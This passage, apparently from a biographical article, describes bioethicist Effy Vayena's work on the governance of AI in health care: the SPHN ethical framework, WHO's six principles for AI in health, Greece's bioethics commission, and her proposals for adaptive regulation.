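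The lab has since worked on such questions with the people who build the systems. In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva et al., 2025), Vayena and Blasimme joined the ETH Zurich machine learning researchers Marine Hoche, Olga Mineeva and Gunnar Rätsch to develop a framework for finding, measuring and reducing bias in clinical models. They derived it from the difficulties of developing an actual model rather than from a list of principles. They look for fairness in patients' health as well as in the model's performance. A model might predict kidney failure equally well in men and women, for example, but the women would still fare worse if doctors took longer to act on warnings about them.

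## What public offices has she held, and what does she say about governing AI?

Vayena has chaired or co-chaired advisory bodies for a Swiss research network, WHO and the Greek state. None of these bodies could make law, but the Swiss network made its grants depend on ethical advice.

### Rules attached to grants

The Swiss Personalized Health Network (SPHN) is a national programme that helps researchers share health data. Vayena contributed to it from the start and chaired its advisory group on ethical, legal and social issues until September 2023, according to SPHN's *Susanne Driessen as new ELSIag Chair* (2023).

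The group included lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and people who could speak for patients. In her slides for the network, *Framework for Responsible Data Processing*, Vayena described the group's job as identifying the main problems, hearing concerns from other parts of the network and sending recommendations to a national board for approval.

Its best-known product is an ethical framework, released on 12 June 2017, which covers everything researchers do with health data from collection to destruction. SPHN's *Responsible Data Processing in Health Research* (2017) explains that the framework was not legally binding, but that researchers had to follow its principles to win and keep a grant from the network. Few of the AI ethics guidelines that Vayena later studied with Jobin and Ienca had a comparable means of enforcement. The threat of losing a grant doesn't affect a company that never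 applies for one, but it gives a hospital team that depends on grants a good reason to comply.

Vayena's own lab did the research for the framework. Blasimme and a colleague, Ania Sitek, led the work under her supervision as chair. This probably gave her more influence over the result than a chair usually has, although the framework belonged to the group.

The group later wrote guidelines on sharing health data with companies and on reporting "actionable" genetic results, meaning those a patient can act on. For example, a researcher studying diabetes may discover that a volunteer carries a gene variant that greatly raises her risk of breast cancer. She could get extra screening if she knew, but she joined a diabetes study and may not want to be told.

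Vayena is also an individual member of the senate of the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences (SAMW), which promotes research and issues ethical guidance for medicine. The academy lists her among the seven people who joined in 2016. Individual membership is an honour for scientific achievement. Under the procedure in SAMW's *Jahresbericht 2025*, senate members and the deans of medical and veterinary faculties propose candidates, a committee draws up a list, and the senate votes.

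Her older curriculum vitae, published by European Forum Alpbach, also lists work on the standing committee for digital society of the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. This committee work does not mean that the Leopoldina elected her as a member.

### Six principles for AI in health

Vayena was on WHO's staff until 2007. In September 2019, WHO set up an expert group on the ethics and governance of AI for health, which she co-chaired with Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics. WHO asked the group to identify ethical problems, develop principles and advise governments, companies and health services, according to WHO's *Health Ethics & Governance*. After eighteen months of deliberation, WHO published the group's guidance on 28 June 2021 (WHO news release) and called it the first global report on AI in health.

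Rohit Malpani, a consultant in France, was the lead writer of this text, according to the acknowledgements in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), a reissue by ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Two WHO officials led the project, and Vayena and Majumder provided "overall guidance".

The group had 21 outside experts, four of them at African institutions and one at a Chilean organisation. Jobin's 2019 complaint that whole continents were missing from the debate therefore applies less to WHO than to most of the bodies she had studied. The drug company Takeda and the human rights organisation Amnesty sent observers.

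WHO endorsed six principles:

- protect people's autonomy
- serve the public interest and keep people safe and well
- make AI transparent, and possible to explain and understand
- make sure that someone is responsible and accountable for it
- include everyone and treat them equitably
- keep AI responsive to people's needs, and sustainable

To see what they might require, suppose a health ministry wants to buy a program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Protecting autonomy means that people, not machines, make the medical decisions, as GovTech's *World Health Organization Releases AI Guidelines for Health* explains, so a doctor would still decide on treatment with the patient. Safety calls for evidence that the program finds the disease without sending many healthy people for more tests. The ministry would need to know how the developer trained and tested the program, and a misdiagnosed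 patient would need someone to hold responsible.

Equity matters if the developer used X-rays from wealthy countries and the ministry's patients are poor and often have HIV, which can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray. For the program to stay responsive and sustainable, the ministry would have to keep checking it after buying it and make sure rural clinics could afford to run it.

Most of this overlaps with the principles that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found to be common in 2019, but the emphasis differs. WHO put autonomy first, although fewer than half of the documents in the 2019 study mentioned it, and included sustainability, which even fewer mentioned.

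The practical advice is the more useful part of the guidance. An annex has separate advice for developers, health ministries and health care providers, and the part for providers begins with the question of whether the AI is necessary and appropriate at all. Other sections cover liability, compensation for errors and data cooperatives, the member-owned schemes that Vayena and Gasser had favoured in 2016. The case studies include a system for predicting adolescent pregnancy in Argentina and skin cancer software that excludes people of colour. WHO does not penalise ministries that ignore the guidance.

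WHO lists several other publications that the expert group has since guided, including guidance on large multi-modal models, which are AI systems that can take in more than one kind of data, such as text and images. These models are harder to govern than the tuberculosis program. A regulator can test that program on X-rays, because reading X-rays is all it does. A general model might draft a doctor's letters and answer a patient's question about a rash, and its developer may not have designed it for either task.

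It is unclear whether Vayena still co-chairs the group. A biography from Sciana, a network of European health leaders, describes her as a recent co-chair. The Delphi Economic Forum's 2026 speaker page describes the role in the present tense, but it also gives a university title she no longer holds.

### Phones in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments adopted the kind of digital surveillance that Vayena had written about in 2015. In *On the responsible use of digital data to tackle the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), Ienca and Vayena argued that large-scale data collection could help to curb the pandemic, but that those collecting the data should not neglect privacy and public trust. In April 2020, she discussed the same problem with the American bioethicist Jeffrey Kahn on a podcast from the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York.

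WHO's publications on AI include ethical advice on proximity tracking for COVID-19. In a typical system, a phone records which other phones have been nearby. If its owner tests positive, the system warns the people who were close enough to catch the virus. This can reach people a human contact tracer could not find, such as a stranger on a train. But if the app is designed to store all the contacts in a central government database, the government also learns who has met whom.

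Vayena was also a member of the Swiss COVID-19 science task force, which advised the Swiss authorities.

### Greece's commission

Greece created its National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics by a law of February 2021 to advise the state and replace an older bioethics commission. Technoethics means the ethics of new technology, especially digital technology. Vayena was the first chair, from 15 April 2021 to 15 December 2023, according to the commission's *Composition*. The vice-chair, the sociologist Charalambos Tsekeris, was then interim chair for more than two years and became chair in May 2026.

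The prime minister appointed the original eleven members, who included computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and the head of a company that develops AI for drug research. The executive had inside knowledge of the industry, which most ethicists lack, but the commission's role was to advise the state on his own line of business.

In a short editorial in Greek, *The National Commission for Bioethics & Technoethics and the new challenges*, Tsekeris and Vayena (2021) wrote that the commission's main aim was to map ethical problems from the point of view of Greek society, through discussion with citizens and interested organisations. They wanted ethicists to move from universal principles to the practical use of particular technologies. Ethicists should also study long-term trends and build scenarios, they wrote, comparing the role to that of Prometheus, who thinks ahead. This is more ambitious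 than ordinary ethics review, in which a committee assesses the plans submitted to it.

In May 2023, while Vayena was chair, the National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics appointed an expert group to help it write recommendations on AI. The commission's *Appointment of High-Level Expert Group of Artificial Intelligence* lists the president of the Greek Patients' Association among the fifteen founding members. Vayena left seven months later, so she had limited time to use the group's advice.

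### Vice president at ETH Zurich

Vayena next served as Associate Vice President for Digital Transformation and Governance for about two years before joining ETH Zurich's Executive Board, according to SNF Nostos. SNF Nostos also names her as director of the university's AI Ethics and Policy Network.

The ETH Board announced her promotion on 18 September 2025, after the university's president, Joël Mesot, proposed her. On 1 January 2026 she succeeded Vanessa Wood as Vice President for Knowledge Transfer and Corporate Relations. The job covers the university's dealings with existing firms and getting research into use outside the university, for example by licensing a patent or helping a researcher start a company.

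As chair of the SPHN group, Vayena helped set conditions for sharing data with companies. In this office, unlike her others, she represents an institution that wants partnerships with them. She had written about how such partnerships go wrong before she took the role.

### Regulating software that changes

On 28 February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, The Economist published a short essay by Vayena and Andrew Morris, the director of Health Data Research UK, who had been a member of the WHO expert group. In *A bioethicist and a professor of medicine on regulating AI in health care*, Vayena and Morris (2023) welcomed the prospect of better diagnosis and cheaper care but wanted clear regulation to protect patients from wrong diagnoses, misuse of their data and biased algorithms. They gave regulators three principles: co-ordination, adaptation and accountability.

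Co-ordination means that national regulators should start working together now, because companies will sell the same tools in many countries. Vayena and Morris pointed out that regulators had worked together quickly during the pandemic, and they wanted to build on existing bodies such as the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities.

Their most detailed proposals concern adaptation. Before approval, they wanted more use of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Firms were often unsure of their legal responsibilities in a sandbox, so they wanted the rights and obligations of everyone taking part to be clarified first. They also favoured rolling review, used for COVID-19 vaccines, in which the regulator examines each batch of data as it arrives instead of waiting for a complete application.

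They wanted regulators to keep checking how the product performs after approval. For example, the manufacturer of a program that estimates the risk of heart disease from a photograph of the retina might want to retrain it every year on new images. If every version needs a fresh approval, patients may spend months with a version known to be worse. The US Food and Drug Administration was drawing up rules under which the manufacturer would set out in advance how the algorithm may change, then test each change to show that the product is still safe and effective. This is a more concrete answer than Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen gave when they described the problem of changing algorithms in 2018.

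Vayena and Morris cited two failures in their discussion of accountability. IBM promoted its Watson system as a great advance in medical care, but it could not work properly with electronic health records and was of little clinical use. DeepMind, Google's AI company, obtained 1.6 million patient records through a partnership with the Royal Free Hospital in London without the patients' knowledge, and the case went to court. Vayena and Morris concluded that regulators should be open about the deals technology companies make with health systems and about who benefits. It would be reasonable to expect the same openness about the university partnerships that Vayena now oversees.

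As associate vice president, she discussed agile regulation and sandboxes again in an interview on the podcast Regulating AI, titled *Balancing AI Innovation and Equitable Health Benefits with Professor Effy Vayena*. The programme notes describe sandboxes as a way to test policies, whereas the essay describes companies using them to test products. A sandbox can do both if a regulator watches how a product behaves under a draft rule and then changes the rule.

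### Could flexible rules fail patients?

This approach may favour companies. The people in a sandbox may be real patients, and a regulator who works closely with a firm for months may come to share its views. Monitoring after approval also detects some problems only after they have hurt someone.

The comparison with vaccines also needs care. Rolling review saved time because officials read the data sooner, but the data came from trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Faster review does not strengthen weak evidence, and a developer may have tested medical software only on old records from a few hospitals.

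Vayena and Morris had a partial reply, since they proposed continuous checks to stop health services from getting stuck with flawed systems that disadvantage some groups. Their proposal also required manufacturers to test changes under a known protocol. For updates, I expect this to protect patients better than a single strict test, because a program can get worse when a hospital buys a new scanner, even if the software stays the same.

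They are less persuasive on the first approval. They did not say how much evidence a regulator should demand before a product leaves the sandbox. They also did not say who should compensate a patient injured inside it, although compensation was part of the systemic oversight that Vayena and Blasimme had proposed in 2018.

The European Union chose a more formal approach in its AI Act, which sets fixed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. In *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), Mateo Aboy, Timo Minssen and Vayena examined what the Act means for medical products that use AI. Minssen, a law professor in Copenhagen, was another member of the WHO group. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

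### Who should take part?

In an interview for The Health Foundation's British podcast *Keeping up with AI in health care* (2023), Vayena said she thought there were already enough AI principles and that she would put her money into turning them into practice. She felt people still needed to consider one more, the effect of AI on the planet.

She said Switzerland was waiting and watching what others did about AI. The Swiss had not used direct democracy to decide questions about it, perhaps because it was too early. She wanted public deliberation before any vote, through citizens' juries or moderated online platforms where people could learn about a technology and raise concerns. She preferred to start locally, because people may care more about what a technology does to their own community than about its effects on the world.

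That is a sensible way to discuss whether a local hospital should use the tuberculosis program. It suits a chatbot that a foreign company sells directly to patients less well, and Vayena acknowledged that such products called for global standards. With international politics struggling, she hoped that scientists and developers might reach a consensus more easily than politicians. But she and Ienca had told the Council of Europe in 2020 that companies may promote self-regulation to avoid binding rules. A technical consensus could give lawmakers a starting point, though developers would still have an interest in what it left out.

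A year later, on 21 November 2024, Vayena gave the Gay Lecture at Harvard Medical School. According to its abstract in Harvard Medical School's *Bioethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), AI raises new ethical problems, and bioethicists must broaden their questions and adapt their methods. The problems she named were again in health care and medical research.

In Maine, she mentioned catastrophic risk only in passing, when she complained that experts discussed AI among themselves while the public got headlines about how it would kill or save everyone. She objected that such headlines are a poor substitute for deliberation. She did not say whether she thought advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

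The WHO guidance has a section on the loss of human control, but it is about clinical care, where doctors and patients may hand over decisions to software. Vayena has also sat on the advisory board of the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report, according to Sciana. That report covers dangers of every kind, and her membership of the board does not show how she would rank them.
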